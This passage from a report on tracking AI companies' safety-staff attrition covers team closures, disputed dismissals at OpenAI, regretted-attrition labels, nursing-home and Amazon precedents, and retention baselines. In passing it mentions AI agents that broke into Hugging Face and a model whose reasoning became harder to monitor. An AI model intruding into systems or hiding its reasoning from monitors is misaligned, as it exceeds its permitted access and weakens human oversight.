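For Superalignment, this would have meant tracking all 25 or so members for at least a year after the team closed. The tracking would have shown how many of them moved to other teams, whereas Goldman reported only that some had.

AGI Readiness, which OpenAI disbanded in October 2024 as Brundage resigned, is harder to classify. In his farewell message, which Obsolete reproduced, Brundage explained that the economic research group, until recently part of his team, would move under the chief economist, and the other members would join various teams. Brundage counts as a resignation. The economists should count as transfers out if they had been doing safety work; otherwise they were never safety staff. The January list would have shown which. The other members' new work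 needs to be checked, because the name of their new team is not enough to classify them.

Some of AGI Readiness's projects were to pass to Mission Alignment, a team that Achiam was then building. OpenAI closed that team too, in February 2026, and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Platformer wrote that OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission, which might make it a communications team, but *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) drew on the company's own description of work to keep AI systems safe and trustworthy. Under the half-time rule, each member would be classified individually. Those who went on to mainly safety work would count as transfers within the safety staff, and the others would count as losses from it.

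Achiam became chief futurist and resigned in July, as Gizmodo reported. By then his old team had been gone for about five months, so a team-based count would miss him. If he had been on a list fixed on 1 January 2026, he would count as a transfer in the first quarter (assuming his new job was not mainly safety work) and as a departure in the third. The annual total of staff lost from safety work should include him only once.

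The Preparedness team, which tests OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks, has lost its head three times without that person leaving the company. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* presented the move as a removal, while Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* quoted a description of it as a "bigger role within the research organization". Which description is fairer doesn't matter for a count, because Mądry stopped leading the safety work either way.

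His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 to become, as he put it, an intern on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI told Obsolete that he would probably remain involved in preparedness "in some capacity" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*), which is not enough to count him as safety staff under the half-time rule. Altman advertised for a new head in December (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and after about five months he moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. That may well still be safety work, in which case he remains on the safety staff and only the post has changed hands.

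So few people head safety teams that a percentage would obscure what happened. The company should instead report every change of head by name, with the date, the new role and the length of any vacancy.

It is unclear whether Preparedness still exists as a team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. A spokesperson then told TNW that the company had not disbanded the team, and that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams now handle these subjects. A rule that follows people gives the same result under either account, while one that applies only when a company closes a team would depend on which account the board believed.

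Someone must still judge whether a new job is mainly safety work. If the manager who ordered the transfer makes that judgement alone, few transfers will count as losses. The company could ask the employee to confirm each classification, and have internal audit check a few of them each year.

The departure total should include every exit, with resignations, dismissals and redundancies also listed separately. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. KJZZ reported that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and that they called the reasons a pretext. Whichever account is correct, a rate that includes only resignations would omit all three.

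### A precedent in nursing homes

American nursing homes already report staff turnover under detailed written rules. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal health insurance agency, publishes star ratings to help people choose a home. In a memo to state inspectors, CMS (2022) announced that it would start posting each home's turnover in January 2022 and include it in the ratings from July. It publishes the percentage of all nursing staff who left over a year, the percentage of registered nurses who left, and the number of administrators who left. CMS justified the measures by citing an association between turnover and quality of care.

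CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) uses job codes in payroll records to identify the registered nurses, licensed practical nurses and nurse aides who count towards turnover. A person must have worked at least 120 hours in the 90 days after their first recorded shift, which excludes people who work only occasional shifts. Agency staff who meet this threshold also count. An AI company could likewise include contractors, who may do much of its safety testing and whose departures would not appear in a list of resignations.

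CMS infers when a nursing home employee left from gaps in their work, rather than asking the home. Under the 2023 rules, it treated a person as gone after 60 consecutive days without work and dated the departure to the last day worked. CMS lengthened the gap to 90 days in *Nursing Home Data and Care Compare Updates* (2024), because the old rule counted new parents as leavers if they took the 12 weeks' leave to which federal law entitles many of them. Someone who returns after the gap counts as a new employee.

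Ilya Sutskever formally left OpenAI in May 2024, but Obsolete reports that he never returned to the office after the attempt to remove Altman the previous November. If he did no work from home either, the nursing-home rule would date his departure six months earlier. To apply this rule, however, CMS needs records from the quarter after the year it is measuring, and homes have 45 days after that quarter ends to submit them, so the figures for a calendar year are not complete until mid-May. An AI company's board can't wait that long, so it would do better to count resignations when people give notice, and use a gap in work only to find those who have stopped working without resigning.

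The agency excludes homes with fewer than five eligible nurses from the two percentage measures because their rates would be unstable. Even in a home with five, each departure moves the rate by 20 percentage points. The agency also excludes a home if it has at least five nurses and the records show them all leaving on the same day. This usually happens because the home has issued new employee numbers. An AI company's records could show similar false departures after it reorganises its safety teams if its software identifies safety staff by cost centre.

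CMS counts administrator departures instead of calculating a percentage, since most nursing homes have only one administrator. A home with no administrator departures in the year gets 30 points towards its staffing score, a home with one gets 25, and a home with two or more gets 10. An AI company's board should count departures among the heads of its safety teams in the same way. CMS also planned to give the lowest turnover scores, from April 2024, to homes that submitted no staffing data or wrong data. A board could likewise treat a missing figure as a breached threshold.

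The formula itself is less suitable. CMS divides the periods of employment that ended during the year by all eligible periods, including those of people who joined in the first half of the year. The result can never exceed 100%, but recruits dilute it heavily. If a team of 30 lost 14 of its original members in a year and hired 20 people by June who all stayed, the formula would give 14 out of 50, or 28%, compared with a cohort loss of 47%. Long-Term Scorecard's *NH Staff Turnover* interprets a national rate above 50% as meaning that more than half the nursing staff present at the start of 2022 had left by the end of the year, but the measure also covers people who arrived after January.

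CMS counts dismissals as well as resignations, and it counts an aide who transfers to another nursing home under the same owner as having left the first. The agency therefore doesn't have to decide why anyone left or whether the home wanted them to stay.

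## Regretted attrition and who decides the label

Many employers call a departure regretted if they wanted the person to stay, and they report the number or rate of such departures as regretted attrition. Boards have good reason to want this figure because a safety team suffers more from losing its five best researchers than its five weakest, although the departure rate is the same. But the label records the company's opinion of the person who left, which usually comes from a manager.

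### The bank tellers

Around 1980, management researchers began to question the assumption that all staff turnover harms an employer. Dalton, Krackhardt and Porter (1981), in *Functional Turnover*, called a resignation dysfunctional if the employer wanted to keep the person, and functional if the employer was better off without them. They tested the distinction on 1,389 tellers at 190 branches of a bank that had agreed to the study because it was worried about its turnover. Over seven months, 441 resigned (31.7%), the bank dismissed 92, and 856 stayed.

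Each leaver's immediate supervisor said whether they would hire the person again, how well the person had performed, and how easily the bank could find someone as good. The researchers then sorted the resignations in two ways. When they judged by quality, a resignation was functional if the supervisor would rather hire someone else or had rated the teller inadequate. That left 256 dysfunctional resignations, or 18.4% of all the tellers. When they judged by how hard the person was to replace, only 121 were dysfunctional, or 8.8%. Excluding resignations that the bank's management thought were unavoidable, such as those for health, family or education, reduced the two figures to 10.0% and 4.3%.

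The highest of these rates is more than seven times the lowest, for the same tellers over the same seven months. Dalton and colleagues concluded that the ordinary resignation rate can greatly overstate the damage. They also warned that the "unavoidable" group was probably too large, because an employee who dislikes the job may find it easier to say they are going back to university.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction is worth making. Beadles (2000), in *An examination of the relationships between turnover functionality, turnover frequency*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that the functionality of turnover was correlated with an organisation's sales growth, while its frequency was not. Sales growth is the wrong test for an AI company's board, though, because a company might well sell more after the people who wanted to delay its products have left.

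### How a departure gets its label

A typical procedure today still resembles the bank's. When an employee gives notice, the manager fills in a form with the last working day, whether the person resigned or the company ended the employment, and a reason from a list. The manager then marks the departure as regretted or not, perhaps based on whether they would rehire the person or on the person's last performance rating. The personnel department checks the form, and a more senior manager may be able to change the label. Executives see the totals every quarter. The departing employee usually doesn't see the label, so they can't contest it.

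Even whether someone resigned or was dismissed can be a matter of judgement. Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, studied departures from a university where the supervisor had to pick one of 19 reasons before the leaver could receive their final pay. He compared these records with questionnaires from 325 former employees and 568 supervisors, and found the records deficient, especially because they allowed only one reason. Employers also sometimes record a firing as a resignation to make the parting less unpleasant. Campion preferred to treat voluntariness as a scale, with someone who takes a better job at one end, someone who is made redundant at the other, and someone who agrees to go after disagreements with management somewhere in the middle.

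Safety staff who fall out with their managers could easily end up in the middle of Campion's scale. Suppose a manager takes a researcher off her project after an argument about testing, and she resigns with a severance payment. The company will probably record a resignation, although she might say it forced her out.

### The manager's conflict of interest

Managers who label departures have an incentive to call them unregretted. A regretted departure leads people to ask why the manager didn't prevent it, while an unregretted one may even look like good management. The incentive is stronger if the manager's bonus depends on the number of regretted departures.

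A critic of management is the easiest person to label as no great loss, even for an honest manager. Suppose a researcher has complained for months that the company cuts its tests short. Her work is exceptional and she would be very hard to replace. When she resigns, her manager answers truthfully that he would rather hire someone else. That answer alone makes her resignation functional under the bank's quality test, a category Dalton and colleagues described as "decidedly beneficial to the organization", but the resignation is dysfunctional under their replaceability test.

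Managers can also label too many departures as regretted. Some will do this for a mediocre colleague out of politeness, or because a high figure helps them argue for a bigger pay budget. These errors add ordinary departures to the total, so they don't make up for the critics missing from it.

### Amazon's targets

Amazon is the best-documented example of pressure on how managers apply these labels, because it has set targets for what it calls "unregretted attrition". The Seattle Times saw internal documents that described a goal of moving 6% of office employees out of the company each year. According to the news site Insider, a manager's target was the percentage of employees the manager wouldn't regret losing, whether they resigned or Amazon dismissed them. Teams in the company's cloud division that missed their target in 2020 had to make up the difference in 2021, so a team that lost 3%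 against a target of 5% would then have to lose 7%. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon encouraged managers who were behind to place underperforming employees in a coaching programme called Focus, and to move those who still fell short into Pivot, the last stage before dismissal.

Some managers adjusted their evaluations of people to fit the target. The Seattle Times reviewed correspondence in which a former manager described changing ratings so that enough of his staff ranked as "least effective". Three managers told Insider that the pressure led them to hire people they intended to fire, in one case to protect the rest of the team.

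Amazon denied hiring people in order to fire them or ranking employees against each other. It told The Seattle Times that its central personnel team had not written some of the documents and that some of the terms were out of date, but it did not dispute that the documents described internal policies. One training presentation warned managers not to lower a rating just to fit the recommended distribution. The evidence comes from leaked documents and a few mostly anonymous managers, so it shows that pressure affected some labels but not how many.

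Amazon wanted enough unregretted departures, whereas an AI company's board would probably want few regretted ones. Either target rewards managers for labelling a departure unregretted. The former Amazon manager also changed employees' ratings while they still worked for him, so a company can't make the label reliable just by taking it from past performance reviews.

Amazon's documents used "regretted" and "unregretted" inconsistently. According to Popular Science's *Amazon's employee retention is not prime, according to leaked data*, one set of leaked documents classed everyone who chose to leave as regretted and those whom Amazon laid off as unregretted. A poor performer's resignation would be a regretted loss under that definition, but it would count toward the managers' targets for unregretted attrition.

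### Six dismissals at OpenAI

Companies generally count only resignations as regretted attrition, so a dismissal is left out however valuable the person was and whatever the real reason. OpenAI has dismissed at least six safety staff since April 2024, and five of them have disputed its account.

OpenAI reportedly accused the first two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, of leaking. Aschenbrenner replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He and OpenAI therefore seem to disagree mainly about whether what he shared was sensitive.

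CNN reported in February 2026 that Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, lost her job after opposing an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male employee, and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

Much more is public about the dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, the technology site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak, and its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found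 that some of them had used disappearing messages on the Signal app to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit.

In a statement printed by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information and described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ reported that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once. OpenAI published no details of the violations because it generally keeps employment matters private. An employer can have good reasons for that, particularly when the details concern trade secrets.

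The researchers deny leaking anything. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's norms as they understood them. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

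Wang says that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, that she later asked the IT department to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. She says she was told that she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing the inbox. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem, and that the unapproved use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

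Later events have not settled the matter. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict outside assessors, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements with METR and three others in November. That counts against their prediction but is little evidence of why they lost their jobs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. Both sides may be partly right, since an employee can break a rule and also be unwelcome as a critic.

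The departure total rises by three on 1 October whoever is right. The record can give the company's reason and note that the employees dispute it. Even if every allegation is true, somebody has to take over the three employees' work. Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Wang had co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and Balesni had worked on tests of whether models follow human intentions.

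OpenAI's statement would be hard to turn into a label. The company said it was "deeply sad" about the outcome and praised the three for their contributions and for challenging ideas, but it stood by its decision. On the bank's form, a supervisor might have rated them excellent and hard to replace but said no to rehiring them. Whatever the answers, the bank's measure of dysfunctional turnover would have excluded the three, because it left out everyone the bank dismissed.

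### Ten leavers and three rates

Suppose that a safety team has an average of 40 members over a year, and ten of them leave.

| Leaver | What happened | Recorded as | Manager's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Joined a rival for higher pay | Resignation | Regretted |
| B | Moved abroad with family | Resignation | Regretted |
| C | Went back to university | Resignation | Regretted |
| D | Left after weak reviews | Resignation | Not regretted |
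| E | Left during a performance plan | Resignation | Not regretted |
| F | Had objected to a shortened test; strong reviews | Resignation | Not regretted |
| G | Had opposed a model's release; strong reviews | Resignation | Not regretted |
| H | Accused of sharing documents; denies it | Dismissal | None |
| I and J | Lost their posts in a reorganisation | Redundancy | None |

Counting all ten departures gives an attrition rate of 25%. Counting only the seven resignations gives a voluntary rate of 17.5%, and counting only the three regretted departures gives 7.5%. If the company also excludes B and C because it could not have kept them, only A remains and the rate is 2.5%, a tenth of the first figure.

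The voluntary and regretted rates, unlike the total rate of 25%, depend on decisions that a reasonable person could have made differently. If the company decides that it pushed E out, the voluntary rate falls to 15%. If someone relabels F and G as regretted because of their strong reviews, the regretted rate rises from 7.5% to 12.5%. If the company had to report to the board whenever the regretted rate passed 10%, those two labels would determine whether it had to report. F and G are also the people the board most needs to hear from about why they left.

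### Making the label harder to bend

Each January, before it knows who will leave, the company could list the people whose loss would seriously weaken its safety work and give the list to a board committee. It would then count anyone on the list who left, including people it had dismissed, as a regretted loss. If the list for the invented team contained A, B, F, G and H, the regretted rate would be 12.5%, and the manager could not lower it after learning why F and G had resigned.

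For the October 2026 dismissals, a list made that January would have predated both the Hugging Face investigation and the article about Astra. A January list would give less protection in a case like Beiermeister's, which became public in February, because the disagreement might already have begun. A manager who expects trouble from a critic can also leave that person off the list, much as the Amazon manager adjusted his ratings. The company should therefore keep the old lists and tell the committee about anyone who leaves within two years of being removed from the list.

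Another remedy is to have someone outside the reporting line choose the label. An internal auditor with no stake in the team's record would probably notice that F and G had strong reviews, but may not be able to judge AI safety research and would have to rely on old reviews and colleagues. The leaver should also state how voluntary the departure was, and the company should keep that answer beside the manager's, since Campion's study gives little reason to trust a single official record. The personnel department is not independent enough to choose the label if its head reports to the chief executive. In October 2026, OpenAI's research leaders publicly defended the dismissals, so an employee who answered to them would have found it awkward to record three regretted losses.

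Neither remedy would establish whether a dismissal was justified, so the board could require an automatic review of every dismissal of safety staff by a lawyer or investigator who reports to one of its committees. The reviewer would read the evidence, hear the employee's side, and check whether the person had recently raised a safety concern and whether the company had tolerated the same conduct from others. Korbak and colleagues wrote that conduct the company considered normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next.

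The workload would be small, since the six known dismissals at OpenAI were spread over two and a half years. If the company feared another leak, it could suspend the person's access immediately, during the review. The review would also need to cover resignations under a settlement or during an investigation, or managers could avoid it by persuading people to resign. Critics could still be dismissed, because the reviewer might find that the company was right. Even then, the board would have heard this from someone other than the managers who made the decision.

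Reporting all three rates together takes little extra work and limits how much bad labels can obscure, though it doesn't prevent them. Suppose ten people leave the invented team again the next year, but the company dismisses five of them and regrets only one of the resignations. The regretted rate falls from 7.5% to 2.5%, which on its own would look like an improvement. But the total rate is still 25% and the voluntary rate has fallen from 17.5% to 12.5%, so a director who sees all three can tell that dismissals and redundancies have risen from three to five, and that the company labels four of the five resignations as non-regretted. The director can then ask about those nine people individually.

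The threshold should apply to all departures, because managers can influence that figure least through labelling. They will sometimes have to explain departures that were no loss to anyone, but they can explain a case like D's in a sentence.

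## Comparing safety staff with other teams and with the labour market

A quarter of a company's safety staff might leave in a year because something is wrong with its safety work, because a rival doubled its pay offers, or because a large block of shares vested for everyone who joined in the same year. To tell these causes apart, a board needs a baseline, meaning an estimate of how many safety staff would have left even if nothing were wrong with the company's safety work.

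### Ratios and differences

The relative departure rate is the safety staff's departure rate divided by that of a comparison group in the same company and period. If 12% of the safety staff and 8% of the other researchers leave in a year, the relative rate is 1.5 and the difference is four percentage points. A safety team of 50 would then lose six people, two more than it would at the other researchers' rate.

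The two measures can disagree about whether things are getting worse.

| | Safety staff | Other researchers | Relative rate | Difference | Extra departures in a team of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 6% | 2% | 3 | 4 points | 2 |
| Busy year | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 10 points | 5 |

The relative rate halves in the busy year, although the number of extra departures more than doubles. The difference between the rates is more useful for judging lost capacity because it converts directly into a number of people. The relative rate is better for noticing when safety staff behave differently from their colleagues, but it becomes erratic when very few people leave the comparison group. If there are 100 other researchers and one of them leaves in the quiet year instead of two, the relative rate jumps from 3 to 6. A board should therefore see both measures, along with the numbers of people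 used to calculate them.

### Choosing the comparison group

| Comparison group | What it controls for | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| All other staff | Company-wide events, such as a change of chief executive | Differences between occupations, and a large share of recent hires |
| Other research teams | Skills, pay and demand from rivals for AI researchers | Grievances that both groups share, and demand for safety specialists |
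| People with the same tenure and seniority | Vesting dates and career stage | The same as other research teams, with far fewer people to compare |
| The same team a year earlier | The type of work and the people it attracts | Changes in the labour market and in who remains |
| Safety teams at rival companies | Demand for safety researchers | Differences between companies in pay, share sales and record-keeping |

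A company's other staff are the easiest comparison group to use and probably the worst. SignalFire (2026), a report from a venture capital firm that analyses career data, puts annual attrition at 12 large technology companies at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff. At these rates, a company with as many engineers as sales and design staff would lose 11% overall. If its safety team also lost 11%, the team would look average despite losing people faster than the engineers.

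Fast growth also complicates the comparison. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). At least 82% of the September 2026 staff had therefore been there for 21 months or less, so a company-wide departure rate would mostly describe newcomers.

Other researchers are a closer match, but they may leave over the same problem as the safety staff. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind introduced a tougher review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some of them, which made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. If such a rule drove out equal shares of both groups, the relative departure rate would stay at 1, although the board would still want to know about the problem.

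Differences in length of service can make a safety team's departure rate look high even when its members are no more likely to leave than colleagues with the same tenure. A company might employ 200 researchers outside its safety team, 140 of them in their first year. Over the next year, 5% of these newcomers leave and 20% of the longer-serving researchers do, perhaps because their shares have vested. That makes 19 departures, or 9.5%. The safety team has 30 members, only six of them newcomers. If they leave at the same rates as colleagues with the same tenure, the team loses about five people, or 17%. Its departure rate is then 1.8 times that of all the other researchers, but the same as that of researchers with similar service.

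Matching on seniority as well would make the comparison even fairer, but the groups would become very small. For example, a company's six most senior safety researchers may have only four counterparts on its other teams.

Comparing the safety team's departure rate with its own past rate avoids having to find a similar team, but a fall may only mean that the critics have already left. Comparing it with rivals' rates has a more basic problem, because no company appears to publish its rate. Moves between rivals also affect both companies' figures, because a company that hires another's safety researchers raises the other's departure rate and may need fewer other recruits.

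For most purposes, the best baseline is the departure rate among the company's other research staff, adjusted for tenure if the group is large enough. The safety team's own rate from earlier years should appear beside it.

### SignalFire's retention figures

Outsiders can't see retention figures for a company's other research teams, so they use figures for whole companies. Reporters most often quote those from SignalFire (2025). Of the employees who had joined at least two years earlier, 80% at Anthropic were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

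Press accounts differ on which employees the 80% figure covers. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, applies it to employees "hired over the last two years", most of whom could not yet have worked there for two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives hiring dates between 2021 and early 2023, which fits SignalFire's definition much better.

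SignalFire took its data from self-reported LinkedIn profiles, so late updates distort its figures as they do Zeki's. TechRepublic mentions two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without updating their profiles. Such delays would make retention look too high. SignalFire also invests in AI start-ups and advertises its data platform as an advantage, so it benefits from publishing findings that attract attention.

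The figures cover everyone from researchers to recruiters and do not separate out safety staff. Meta's figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess because of their small headcounts and short histories.

Zeki's data give some idea of the possible error. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports SignalFire's August 2025 estimate that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one who left. Zeki found 22 arrivals for each departure among research and engineering staff that year. The firms used different job categories and periods, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain an eightfold gap. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, so data from public profiles may be good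 enough to rank companies but too rough to measure how fast people leave.

SignalFire published a newer edition in June 2026, but it gives no two-year retention figures for individual AI companies. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, was still quoting the 2025 figures that year. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reports four-year retention for engineers at large technology companies, but leaves out the newer AI companies because they lack long-term data. The share of engineers who stayed for four years fell from nearly 59% in 2015 to just over 52% in 2024, which implies a rise from about 0.13 to 0.16 departures per person-year.

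### How many departures to expect

Despite their faults, the SignalFire figures allow a rough check on Kokotajlo's estimate that about 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff left within roughly eight months. If people leave at a constant rate, 67% retention over two years implies −ln(0.67) ÷ 2, or about 0.20, departures per person-year. Eight months is a third of two years, so a team of 30 that hired no replacements would be expected to lose 30 × (1 − 0.67^(1/3)), or about 3.7, people in that time. If the company replaced every leaver immediately, the expected number of departures would be 4.0.

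| Company whose retention is the baseline | Retention over two years | Departures per person-year | Expected departures from 30 people in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| DeepMind | 78% | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 0.20 | 3.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 0.22 | 4.1 |

Kokotajlo's figure of 14 is more than three times the highest of these numbers. If the group had kept shrinking at that pace for two years, about 15% of its members would have remained.

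The baseline could easily be far off. It describes people in their first two years at the company, whereas some of the AGI safety staff had been there longer. It also averages over a longer period than the eight months in question, and everyone at OpenAI may have been more likely to leave in 2024. But doubling OpenAI's rate to 0.40 raises the expected number of departures only to seven. At the rate of 0.94 that Kokotajlo's figures imply, a company of 770 people, OpenAI's size in November 2023, would lose about 360 in eight months, and reporters would almost certainly have noticed.

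If Kokotajlo's numbers are even roughly right, AGI safety staff left OpenAI several times faster than its employees overall, though chance might account for part of the gap. SignalFire has no separate figure for other OpenAI researchers, so the calculation can't show whether they were leaving at a similar pace. It also can't show why anyone left.

### Vesting, share sales and recruitment drives

Some events, such as changes to share vesting, can affect when people leave, whatever they think of the company's safety work. Technology companies typically make new employees wait 12 months for their first shares, a condition known as a cliff. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change. *Amid talent war, OpenAI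 ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to be able to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares.

Ending a vesting cliff can cause a temporary rise in departures. In a team of 30, three recruits a year might decide in the autumn that they want to leave but wait until January for their shares. If the company ends the cliff for new hires in December 2025, the three who joined in 2025 still leave in January 2026. The three who join in 2026 have no reason to wait, so they leave that autumn. The team then has six departures in 2026 instead of three, and its departure rate rises from 10% to 20%, even though staff are no less happy than before.

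A stock market listing affects far more people at once. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after Anthropic reported its 2026 results. Most must then schedule each sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days after making the plan before they can sell, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

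These dates limit when people can sell their shares but don't stop them from leaving. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists former employees among the shareholders who can sell in the first weeks, so people who leave apparently keep that chance. But a researcher who has just received a large sum can afford to resign, while unvested shares remain a reason to stay. At the end of September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, Khaleej Times reports, leaving about $46 billion unvested.

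Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for shares in private companies, told CNN that Anthropic had lost very few people because employees knew what leaving would cost them (reported in Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*). If he is right, Anthropic's low departure rate before the listing is weak evidence that its safety staff were content. A rise in departures in 2027 could likewise come from people who had decided to leave long before. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the prospect of such a rise.

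OpenAI has postponed its listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday*. A comparison of safety-staff departures at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2027 would therefore partly reflect the difference in when staff can sell their shares.

Recruitment drives can cause a similar surge. In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple to staff Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. According to the French article *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*, Sam Altman claimed that some of his staff had been promised signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and OpenAI later announced a $1.5 million bonus for people who stayed. A retention bonus may only postpone a departure until the company has paid it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused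 to match Meta's offers, arguing that this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues.

DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to agreements not to join a rival for six to 12 months, and pays their salaries during that time although they do no work. Payroll records could therefore date a departure up to a year late. If a researcher resigned in March in protest at a model's release, the departure might not appear until the following March, and the board would then look for a different cause.

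### Comparing changes between teams

A board can remove some of these effects by comparing how much each group's departure rate has changed, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose that in a year when a rival recruits heavily, the departure rate rises from 10% to 22% among safety staff and from 8% to 16% among other researchers. Those are increases of 12 and eight percentage points. The difference is four points, or two people in a safety team of 50.

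This assumes that the rival's offers added the same number of percentage points to both rates. They could instead have multiplied both rates by the same factor. The other researchers' rate doubled, so the safety staff's would have doubled too, to 20%, leaving only two points, or one person, unexplained. Records from earlier years may show which assumption fits better, but often won't when teams are this small.

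Anthropic's listing shows how the same event can affect the two groups unequally. Options that employees held at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price (the amount paid for each share) of 52 cents, compared with $2.91 for all options outstanding in September 2026. Early recruits also tended to receive more valuable awards. If safety staff joined earlier on average than other researchers, the listing gave more of them enough money to leave, and a board comparing changes in the two groups' departures would mistake the extra departures for a safety problem. Comparing people who joined in the same year would remove much of this error.

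Comparing safety staff with other researchers fails when a rival wants safety researchers in particular. If the rival hires four people from a safety team of 50 and approaches nobody else, the gap between the two groups' departure rates grows by eight percentage points, and the other researchers' rate doesn't show why. Anthropic attracts such people. It told Mint that talented people choose it partly for its commitment to safety. 王's *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？* reports that Nicholas Carlini, who left DeepMind for Anthropic, wrote that its staff cared about the same safety problems as he did and would let him work on them.

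The opposite error occurs when a rival mainly wants people who build models. Suppose its offers raise the other researchers' departure rate from 8% to 20%, while the safety staff's rises from 10% to 16%. Three more people left the safety team of 50 than in the previous year, and all three might have resigned in protest. The comparison still looks reassuring, because the safety staff's rate rose six points less than the other researchers' rate.

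Excluding everyone hired by a rival would not solve the problem, because unhappy staff are more tempted by outside offers. Jan Leike, for example, criticised OpenAI's priorities as he left in 2024 and then joined Anthropic, so a board that excluded him would have discarded a clear warning.

A better test would compare several companies that lose staff to the same rival. If Anthropic hired 10% of OpenAI's safety staff and 10% of DeepMind's in a year, Anthropic's appeal would be the more likely explanation. If it hired 10% of OpenAI's and 2% of DeepMind's, OpenAI's board would have more reason to look for a cause inside the company.

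The published figures don't show whether OpenAI or DeepMind loses a larger share of its safety staff to Anthropic. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely for DeepMind. These ratios cover engineers in general, and they rise when fewer people leave Anthropic, even if the number joining it stays the same. In Zeki's data on people who left DeepMind, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, but these figures don't separate out safety staff either. For that comparison, OpenAI and DeepMind would each have to tell the same third party how many safety staff they had at the start of the year and how many of those had gone to Anthropic by the end.

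## What small numbers allow a board to conclude

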